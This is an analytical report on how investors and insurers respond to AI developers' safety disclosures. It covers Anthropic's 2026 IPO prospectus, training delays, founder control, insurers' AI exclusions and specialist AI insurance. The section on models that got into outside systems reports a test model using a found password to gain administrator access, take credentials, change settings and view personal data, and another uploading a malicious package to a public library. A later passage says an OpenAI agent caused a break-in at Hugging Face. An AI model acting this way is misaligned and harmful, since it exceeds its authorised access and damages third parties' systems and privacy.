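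A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to add text about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023, before any law required such a document. According to the added text, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), internal estimates indicated that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it would trigger additional safety rules.

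Anthropic evidently thought a threshold in a safety policy could matter to shareholders. The amendment also gave the public a kind of forecast that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give only to the AI Office, although it used the word "imminently" instead of a date. But Anthropic had adopted the policy voluntarily, and the company itself connected the threshold to the share offering. Nothing in the amendment shows that an investor had asked about the threshold.

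### The models that got into outside systems

Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also described past accidents. Before releasing four of its models, Anthropic tested their hacking abilities with an outside partner. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left it online, and the models got into other people's real systems. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

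In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator privileges. It then accessed more credentials, changed settings and looked at an individual's personal data. Anthropic notified the people affected and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in the environments it considered riskier.

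Investors could have known about much of this since the summer. By then Anthropic had said that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and the EU's AI Office was asking it for more information. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls from the earlier coverage that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the real public library for Python. The press counted three organisations and Anthropic counted four models in the prospectus, so the figures are compatible, but they don't show whether the prospectus included an additional case.

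Nobody outside the company and the government can tell whether Anthropic reported the incidents to California, because the state keeps such reports confidential. Anthropic may not have had to report them, since SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident seems to exclude such events unless the model deceived its developer. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had found no evidence of models deliberately trying to escape human oversight. If that is right, the most alarming events in the prospectus probably fell outside California's reporting rules. Investors learned of them first from the company's statements and then from the prospectus, over which they could sue if it was misleading.

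### Orders, price and the first day of trading

A company going public proposes a price range, and its banks collect orders from investors before setting the final price. Investors who dislike a risk can order fewer shares or bid a lower price. If Anthropic's warnings had frightened many investors, the price should have ended up near or below the bottom of the range. Anthropic's range was $70 to $78, and on 18 November it set the price at $83, about 6% above the top.

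Companies hold most of their meetings with large investors in private during these weeks, so there is little public record of what worried them, though analysts' notes help. Before Anthropic filed, PitchBook (2026), a provider of data on private companies, drew up a scorecard of questions for the prospectus to settle. It planned to lower one score unless Anthropic showed a credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029. It scored governance at 8.0, which could change to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 after the prospectus came out. PitchBook wanted to know whether the founders would have voting control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, would keep its status. The trust has some connection with safety, but PitchBook scored it as a question of who would run the company.

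The doubts about Anthropic's valuation in early November coincided with new financial figures. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million had become a loss of $567 million. According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed the change from profit to loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Mowshowitz had already noted that growth was slowing and that customers disliked some of Anthropic's recent models. He estimated from prediction markets that the quarter's revenue had lowered the company's expected value by about 4% before its shares had begun to trade.

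On 18 November, as the sale was ending and Anthropic set the price, the Center for AI Safety published a statement with many signatories that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. That decision had been public for nine months, so investors had ample time to take it into account, but they had only hours to react to the statement before Anthropic set the price.

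They had a little longer before trading began the next day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes, in a link to its market coverage, that the shares opened 34% above the offer price. They closed 17% above it, at about $97. More than 100 protesters were outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself. A first-day gain of 17% is close to the long-run average for American listings, so it suggests neither panic about safety nor unusual enthusiasm.

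None of this proves that investors ignored the warnings. They may have read them carefully and thought the dangers remote, or bid less than they would have without the warnings. The framework might also have reassured them. A better test would compare Anthropic with a nearly identical company that had a different safety record, but no such company exists.

Investors also have a reason not to price the worst outcome at all. If an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity within a decade, that belief reduces the expected payoff from an Anthropic share by a tenth. But it does the same to a share in a supermarket chain, so the investor gains nothing by selling one to buy the other. A share price can reflect a disaster that ruins Anthropic but not the rest of the economy. If the chance of that were 5%, a share otherwise worth $100 would be worth $95. Many of the disasters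 that people fear from AI fall between these two cases. They would do huge damage to outsiders, but shareholders couldn't lose more than they invested.

Even a strong reaction would have cost Anthropic little compared with the money it had. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, and existing holders sold the rest (Anthropic 2026). At $83 a share, Anthropic raised $79.4 billion before fees. At $70, the bottom of the price range, it would have raised $12.4 billion less. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash before the sale at $131 billion, so the lower price would have left it with nearly $200 billion, about 6% less than it actually had afterwards. It would probably not have cancelled its next training run over that difference.

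### One training delay or two

Anthropic delayed training in 2026, and investors heard about it twice. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic did not name the model, say when the delay happened or explain whether the delay had changed the release schedule.

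On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with more detail. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

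These may well be the same delay. Both concern a new model's pretraining and the security of its weights, and six weeks is more than a month. Anthropic could have decided in October to postpone a start planned for November, then described that decision in the prospectus before the original date arrived. But the past tense in the prospectus would also fit an earlier delay that was already over, and the only reason reported in October was theft, with no mention of alignment. Because the prospectus gives no date or model name, outsiders can't tell whether there were one or two delays, and they have no basis for adding the two figures and crediting the company with ten weeks or more.

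Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter argued that the company was making other sacrifices too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. The disclosure laws don't require developers to publish their training schedules, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic originally planned. The staff moves would be harder to fake, because too many employees would know.

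Whichever reading is right, Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons. It did not mention the cost of capital, and it had just raised more money in its listing than any company before it. So the delay is evidence that a developer can slow its own training for safety reasons, but not that investors made Anthropic do so.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, shortly after the essay appeared. The rise may not mean that investors reward caution in general. They could sensibly favor caution about weight security, because a thief could get for nothing what Anthropic had spent heavily to create. Shareholders might gladly accept a six-week delay to protect their main asset, but the same reasoning would not extend to a delay that protected only the public.

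But a single morning's rise is poor evidence even for that much. The event studies of toxic releases estimated each share's normal behaviour from months of earlier trading. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, too few to show reliably how they usually moved with the market or how large their ordinary swings were. On the first day they had fallen by nearly 13% between the opening and the close, so a rise of 7% may not be unusual.

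The market had been shut since Friday, and over the weekend people in the industry passed around rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so the rumours had some basis. A trader who believed them on 30 November had a reason to buy that was unrelated to the delay. The essay also contained other news, including the staff moves and Amodei's proposals for federal legislation.

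If the two accounts describe a single delay, the case for a reward is even weaker, because careful investors would have known since October that Anthropic had put off a training run by more than a month. Only the dates, the extra time and the concern about alignment would have been new to them.

### SpaceX's listing

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it owns xAI, which has a much worse reputation for safety than Anthropic. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. SpaceX took over xAI soon afterwards. It had to describe the material risks of the combined business to investors under the same securities rules as Anthropic, and it still raised $75 billion.

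That result shows that a poor record on AI need not prevent a very large sale of shares, but not whether the record lowered demand. Buyers were also paying for SpaceX's rockets and satellite internet service, and someone who thought badly of Grok might have bought the shares for those businesses alone. There was no share price for SpaceX without xAI to compare against. The Grok scandals were also failures of ordinary safeguards, much less severe than the mass casualties and billion-dollar damage that the state laws require safety frameworks to address. Anthropic and SpaceX suggest that investors will fund developers with very different approaches to safety, but the two businesses differ in too many other ways to tell whether investors paid less for either because of its approach.

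### Private investors, shareholder votes and credit ratings

Investors had put about $141 billion into Anthropic before it went public, by Mowshowitz's count. Some of them may have studied its safety policies. Private investors can ask a company for confidential documents during due diligence, before they invest, and they rarely publish what they conclude. No investor in a private funding round is publicly known to have cited a mandated safety framework as a reason for a lower price or a stricter term, but because such rounds are secret, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that none did.

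Shareholder proposals leave a better record, since companies print them and publish the votes. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and the proposal received more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting. Alphabet and Meta shareholders voted that year on proposals about misinformation from generative AI. These votes all came before SB 53 took effect, so they are evidence that shareholders want disclosure, but not that they use the disclosures they now have.

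Anthropic and SpaceX listed too recently to add much evidence. American securities rules have long required shareholders to hold their shares for at least a year before they can put a proposal on a company's ballot. On that basis, someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the listing would have to wait until late 2027 to submit one.

Proxy advisers also influence how large funds vote. Glass Lewis, one of the two leading firms, added AI to its American guidelines for 2025. It may recommend votes against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. A safety framework could help Glass Lewis judge that oversight, but the policy applies only after shareholders have been harmed, so it would not cover a developer that made money by exposing the public to a grave risk. No published voting recommendation or credit rating appears to depend on a framework or transparency report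 required by the new laws. This is a little surprising for credit ratings, because lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about a developer's risk-taking.

### Founder control

Shareholders who wanted to change Anthropic's approach to safety would have few votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares with very different powers.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
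|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

The founders' 50.1% applies to general shareholder votes, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. The trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, appoint the rest of the board. Mowshowitz reads this structure to mean that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that the trust would take charge if enough founders left. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage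 For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the structure could make it hard for them to replace directors and managers.

The founders' control protects the company both from investors who want it to move faster and from those who want it to slow down. Amodei could announce a delay less than two weeks after the listing without fearing that impatient funds would vote out the board. On the day trading began, he had said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, and the founders have the votes to support that promise. But a pension fund that read the safety framework and wanted Anthropic to stop training would be just as powerless, so decisions about safety depend more on the founders' own judgement.

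Anthropic's legal form gives shareholders a narrow alternative. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these duties could conflict with its financial performance. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed benefit corporation's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. But courts give wide discretion to directors who are informed and have no personal conflict of interest, so a shareholder would struggle to win merely by arguing that the directors had put too little weight on safety.

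Founders hold similar power at several other developers. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so investors would have a better chance of using safety disclosures to win a vote there.

Unhappy investors in the founder-controlled companies can still sell their shares. Heavy selling would lower the share price, which would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares and reduce the value of employees' stock. At Anthropic, the effect on employees would come first, because after the listing the company had enough cash to wait before selling more shares.

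## General insurers' AI exclusions and losses too large to cover

Many businesses that use AI are insured against some of its mistakes, even if they never sought that cover, through commercial general liability policies, the standard insurance against claims from outsiders. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages their property or wrongs them in certain other ways, such as defaming them in an advertisement. Insurers wrote the usual wording before companies let chatbots talk to customers, so it neither mentions AI nor excludes it. If a furniture shop's chatbot gives bad assembly instructions and a shelf falls on a customer, the shop's insurer would normally pay, just as it would if an employee had given the instructions.

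Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and may not know that the shop uses AI at all. The shop can't be sure it is covered either, because the policy doesn't mention AI and the question is left to a court. A Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

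Insurers paid for hacking losses under policies that never mentioned hacking, then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. They have begun to do the same with AI.

### The Verisk forms and the insurers' own wording

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three endorsements, which are amendments that insurers can add to a policy. Claims Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each. The examples in the table are invented.

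| Form | What it removes, if it arises out of generative AI | Example of a loss no longer covered |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer is hurt after following a chatbot's instructions |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work | A heater overheats because of AI-written control code |

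The forms define generative AI broadly, as a machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. American courts have often read "arising out of" broadly too, requiring only some causal connection. An insurer might therefore refuse a claim over a badly built staircase because the architect had used a chatbot to check a measurement. Lyons expects disputes over how much the wording excludes.

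Even without an AI exclusion, general liability insurance mostly does not cover purely financial losses. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline had to honour it at a cost of 812 Canadian dollars. No one was hurt, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid. Companies that insure against such errors do so under professional liability policies (also called errors and omissions). Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that insurers have started adding AI exclusions to those policies too.

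By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, using wording of their own. Berkley's exclusion is the broadest, covering any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including a product or service that merely incorporates it. As CSIS objects, a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, but the lawyer usually has good reason to leave it out, because the insurer has the money to pay the claim. The greater danger for the policyholder is that the facts later show AI was involved, because careful wording of the complaint can't then avoid the exclusion.

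AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase over time, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG also said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion. It wanted the option of using it later, and many of the filings that followed may have had the same purpose.

### How far exclusions had spread by late 2026

The most widely repeated figure comes from the news site The Information, which reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. CSIS adds that more than 60 insurance groups had filed requests, mostly using the ISO forms. These figures don't measure how many policies exclude AI, because an insurer with an approved form can attach it to every policy, to a few risky ones or to none.

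There is less evidence that insurers are using the exclusions. In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of generative AI exclusion records in force at 2,369, and in September *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gave a similar order of magnitude. Millions of American businesses buy liability cover, so a few thousand exclusions would affect only a small share of them, although one record may not correspond to one policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported, also in September, that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

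CSIS also relies on a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. The table marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these would be excluded in any year, so the total doesn't measure how much cover insurers have withdrawn. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't pay for a stolen patent whether or not AI was involved. The table also dates from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect, so it doesn't show what they changed.

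By the autumn, brokers were telling clients to check their policies, as Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Insurance Journal's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often only one of several causes of a familiar kind of loss, and that nobody will be able to separate it out. Brokers earn their living by selling cover, so one would expect them to dislike exclusions, but Studer has a good point. As more companies use AI for routine work, an exclusion for anything arising out of it could exclude almost everything.

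By late 2026, insurers had obtained the right to exclude AI very widely and seemed to have used it on a modest but growing number of policies. Most policies last a year, so the 2027 renewals will give a much better measure of how often insurers use it.

### Why a shared model is hard to insure

Doyle also said that claims had been very limited so far. Insurers worry less about the claims they have seen than about the possibility of thousands arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

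Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million AI-related loss. On average, 100 of them have a loss each year, so the insurer pays $100 million.

If the losses are independent, the total stays close to that average. The number of losses has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.95. The number will exceed roughly 126 (100 + 2.58 × 9.95) in only one year in 200, so a 1-in-200 year costs about $126 million.

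Now suppose all the policyholders use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that this model fails for everyone. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is still $100 million, but a 1-in-200 year now costs about 80 times as much as before.

| How the losses arise | Average year | 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $100 million | About $126 million |
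| From four models, each used by a quarter of the policyholders | $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| From one model used by everyone | $100 million | $10 billion |

Spreading the policyholders across four models that fail independently offers only limited protection. At least one of the four still fails in almost 4% of years, costing $2.5 billion.

The insurer must hold capital for bad years, and its shareholders want a return on that capital. If it holds enough for a 1-in-200 year and pays 8% a year on the amount above the average loss, independent losses add about $2 million to its annual costs, and each policyholder pays around $10,200 before expenses. If the policyholders share one model, the added cost is $792 million, and each pays about $89,200. A business with a 1% chance of losing $1 million would be foolish to pay that, so the insurer can't sell the cover and may as well exclude the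 risk.

Real losses should fall somewhere in between, because companies use the same model for different tasks and some have staff who would catch a mistake. CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But the paper also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update crashed computers at many companies. Cyber insurers survived that outage, so a shared cause does not always make a risk uninsurable.

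An insurer working out where its own policyholders fall would want to know which model each of them uses and for what, but most insurers don't know this. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and concluded that insurers collected little data on the use of AI. A developer's safety framework would not fill this gap, because the missing information is about the policyholders.

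### Insurance for the developers themselves

Frontier developers face much larger potential losses than the furniture shop and find them harder to insure. Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. A catastrophe could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic made this warning in a securities disclosure, and SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much insurance they have.

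Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also points to indemnities with no upper limit and to the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders when shareholders or others sue them. But a copyright case is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A plan for preventing bioweapons or loss of control would not have helped an underwriter predict the authors' lawsuit.

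The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured emerging AI risks for up to $300 million. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower, but the sources agreed that it was far too little to cover the lawsuits the company faced.

Both companies have reportedly considered using their own funds instead. Anthropic considered using investors' money for future settlements. Both also looked into setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some of their cyber risks. A captive may have tax advantages and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but the owner still pays the first losses.

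Self-insurance ties up money that could otherwise pay for computing power, but the cost looks bearable. If Anthropic had set aside $5 billion (a hypothetical figure) before its listing, the reserve would have been less than 4% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates it held. The copyright settlement was a serious expense in 2025, when the company was much smaller, but it equals about eight days of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

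An uninsured developer might be more careful because it pays for its own accidents, up to the value of the company.

A developer that cannot get insurance can still train a model unless the law requires cover, and the AI safety laws of California, New York and the EU do not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as operators of nuclear power stations must. Given the insurance capacity reported in 2025, developers might have been unable to meet a requirement for even a few billion dollars of cover. They would then have had to wait for the market to grow or for a government to share the risk.

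### Did insurers use the safety disclosures?

No insurer appears to have publicly cited a safety framework, a transparency report or an incident report as its reason for excluding AI. Insurers have given much more general reasons. AIG mentioned the breadth of the technology and the likely growth in claims. Mosaic regarded AI as too much of a "black box", according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). Verisk's vice president said that AI would create exposures nobody had contemplated and that insurers appreciated the flexibility.

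The dates also make it unlikely that mandated disclosure prompted the first exclusions. ISO published its forms in 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. Some developers had voluntary frameworks by then, which ISO's drafters could have read, but the lawsuits were a more obvious source of concern. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted a 137% increase in American cases involving generative AI from 2024 to 2025.

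Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting a second round of exclusions, this time for AI agents, which take actions on a computer with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that one of its agents was responsible, so the drafting was not a response to either announcement. The incident may well persuade more insurers to adopt the new forms when they are ready. If so, they will have responded to voluntary announcements and press coverage, since incident reports under the state laws remain confidential.

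People in the insurance trade pay attention to what developers publish. In Insurance Business' *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (2026), the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the catastrophe warning in Anthropic's prospectus "a signal". The remark shows that an insurer noticed a securities disclosure, but not that Liberty changed a policy because of it. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find software flaws faster than people can, Insurance Times quoted a commentator who thought the reaction of banks and regulators was a better signal than anything Anthropic said, because marketing alone would not have produced that reaction.

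The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re came closest to judging how useful such information is for underwriting. In June 2026 it concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restricted access to the most capable ones and public tests had become too easy to show differences between models. It said this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", which suggests that no transparency report was good enough for underwriting.

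Better incident data might help more. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary, anonymous reporting of ordinary failures and compulsory reporting of severe incidents in fields such as healthcare. Illinois passed a law in July requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the frontier safety laws leave out most ordinary failures. Data on those failures would let actuaries estimate how often AI goes wrong.

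### Who bears the lost cover

CSIS argues that exclusions will slow AI adoption, because many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. Its paper compares AI to oil shipping. In 2012 the United States and Europe cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, nearly all major oil ports refused uninsured ships, and Iran's exports fell steeply. CSIS wants governments to restore cover through better data, narrower exclusions, licensed verifiers and a federal backstop for the largest losses. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the research.

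The tanker comparison is imperfect because ports demanded insurance, so a ship without it could not do business, while no comparable authority checks whether a law firm's chatbot is insured. Large customers are a closer parallel, since CSIS says they routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. A software supplier whose policy excludes AI could lose contracts that way, and might decide to use less AI.

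Exclusions can deter only the companies that know about them, and Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, after ISO's forms had been available for six months. It might have grown faster without them, but any effect was too small to stand out. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found that more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. This suggests that they plan to keep using it.

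The insurance law experts Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a dedicated market would develop. Verisk's vice president also defended exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market. An underwriter who can exclude AI may keep covering a company's other risks, such as fires and falls, instead of refusing the company altogether. So CSIS is probably right that exclusions discourage some uses of AI, especially by small firms with cautious customers, but its talk of bringing the AI revolution to "a screeching halt" goes far beyond the evidence.

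The direct cost of an exclusion falls on the company using AI. For example, suppose a retailer pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model, the model writes an advertisement that defames a competitor, and the competitor wins $5 million. If the retailer's policy doesn't mention AI, its insurer would probably pay and could then try to recover the money from the developer. But OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and an insurer that takes over a customer's claim is normally bound by the same limit. On those terms, the insurer could recover at most $200,000. If the policy has a CG 40 48 exclusion, the retailer pays the $5 million and can recover up to the same $200,000. The developer's maximum liability is the same in both cases, but with the exclusion it no longer faces an insurer with the lawyers and patience to pursue it.

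The developer loses directly if its own insurer adds an exclusion. For a company whose whole business is generative AI, CG 40 47 would remove most of the value of a general liability policy. The developer's other losses would come from customers using less AI or from victims' claims. The competitor in the example never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the limit does not bind it. If the retailer is uninsured and can't pay, the competitor has a stronger reason to sue the developer as well, but it would have to persuade a court that the developer was at fault.

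## Specialist AI insurance and what its underwriters ask for

While general insurers were adding AI exclusions, a few others began selling policies that explicitly cover AI. Their underwriters have more reason than most to find out how an AI system behaves, because they will pay for its mistakes. They should therefore have more use for a frontier developer's safety documents than anyone else in the insurance trade.

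### Policies that name AI

Several sellers are small companies that write policies with larger insurers' money. Armilla, founded in Canada in 2020, is a coverholder, meaning insurers in the Lloyd's of London market let it write policies on their behalf. Lloyd's calls it the first coverholder devoted solely to AI liability in *Armilla AI*, and Armilla's *AI Insurance* lists Chaucer, Axis and Convex as its backers. Apollo, Atrium and QBE back Testudo, another coverholder, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*.

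The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 it insured the voice AI company ElevenLabs, with established insurers backing the policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

The German reinsurer Munich Re sells a product called aiSure, and its subsidiary HSB has designed AI cover for small and medium-sized businesses. HSB offers this cover through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies once regulators approve, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

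| Policy | Customers | What triggers payment | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Companies that develop or use AI | Claims over AI errors, false answers or poor performance | An assessment of the AI system |
| AIUC | Companies that sell or use AI agents | Financial loss from false answers; data leaks | An audit and repeated technical tests |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Companies that develop or use AI | Losses from a system's inaccuracy | Munich Re's own analysis of the system |
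| HSB | Small and medium-sized businesses | Injury, property damage or advertising injury from AI | Unclear |
| Testudo | Companies that use generative AI | Outsiders' claims over what the AI produced | The model's provider, the use and the type of business |

The events that trigger a payout differ more than the table shows. Armilla's chief executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company assesses a model and then pays if its performance declines. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% would qualify, but a single wrong answer from a chatbot performing as expected might not. Armilla has since widened its policy, and FF News describes an "all-risks" version that also covers regulatory violations, data leaks and the usual general liability claims.

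Other differences concern the boundary with cyber insurance. Rooprai and Saini (2026) note in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that cyber insurers spent years defining a hack before AI agents complicated the definition. Chaucer and Armilla now sell a joint product with rules for dividing a loss between them. According to Armilla, Chaucer pays for ransomware and system outages, while Armilla pays when a model gives a wrong output or an agent takes a wrong action without a cyber event. If a fraudster tricks an agent into paying false refunds, the loss could fall under either insurer's cover, so it helps to have agreed on the rules beforehand.

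Under that joint product, a customer can buy $25 million or more of AI cover alongside $10 million of cyber cover, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Testudo offers up to $9.25 million. The other insurers' maximum limits are less clear. These sums would help a software company with a faulty chatbot, but $25 million is less than 2% of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025. For now, specialist cover mainly suits companies that use frontier models, so it will mostly affect frontier developers through those customers.

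New sellers keep entering the market. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell announced a policy in November 2026 for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) links the launch to the spread of ISO's exclusions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure against those it fails to block.

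### How AIUC checks an agent

AIUC has published its requirements in unusual detail. In July 2026 it sent the full text of its standard, AIUC-1, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The submission, *Response to Consultation*, shows what a specialist insurer wants to know and whether any of that information comes from the developer of the underlying model.

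Suppose a start-up sells a customer service agent that runs on a frontier developer's model and can issue refunds. The start-up first completes a scoping questionnaire with an AIUC-accredited auditor. The agent's capabilities and design determine which controls apply. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that an internal agent with little access to data needs fewer controls than one that deals with customers and sees their records. A company that already manages its AI carefully may complete the certification in five to ten weeks.

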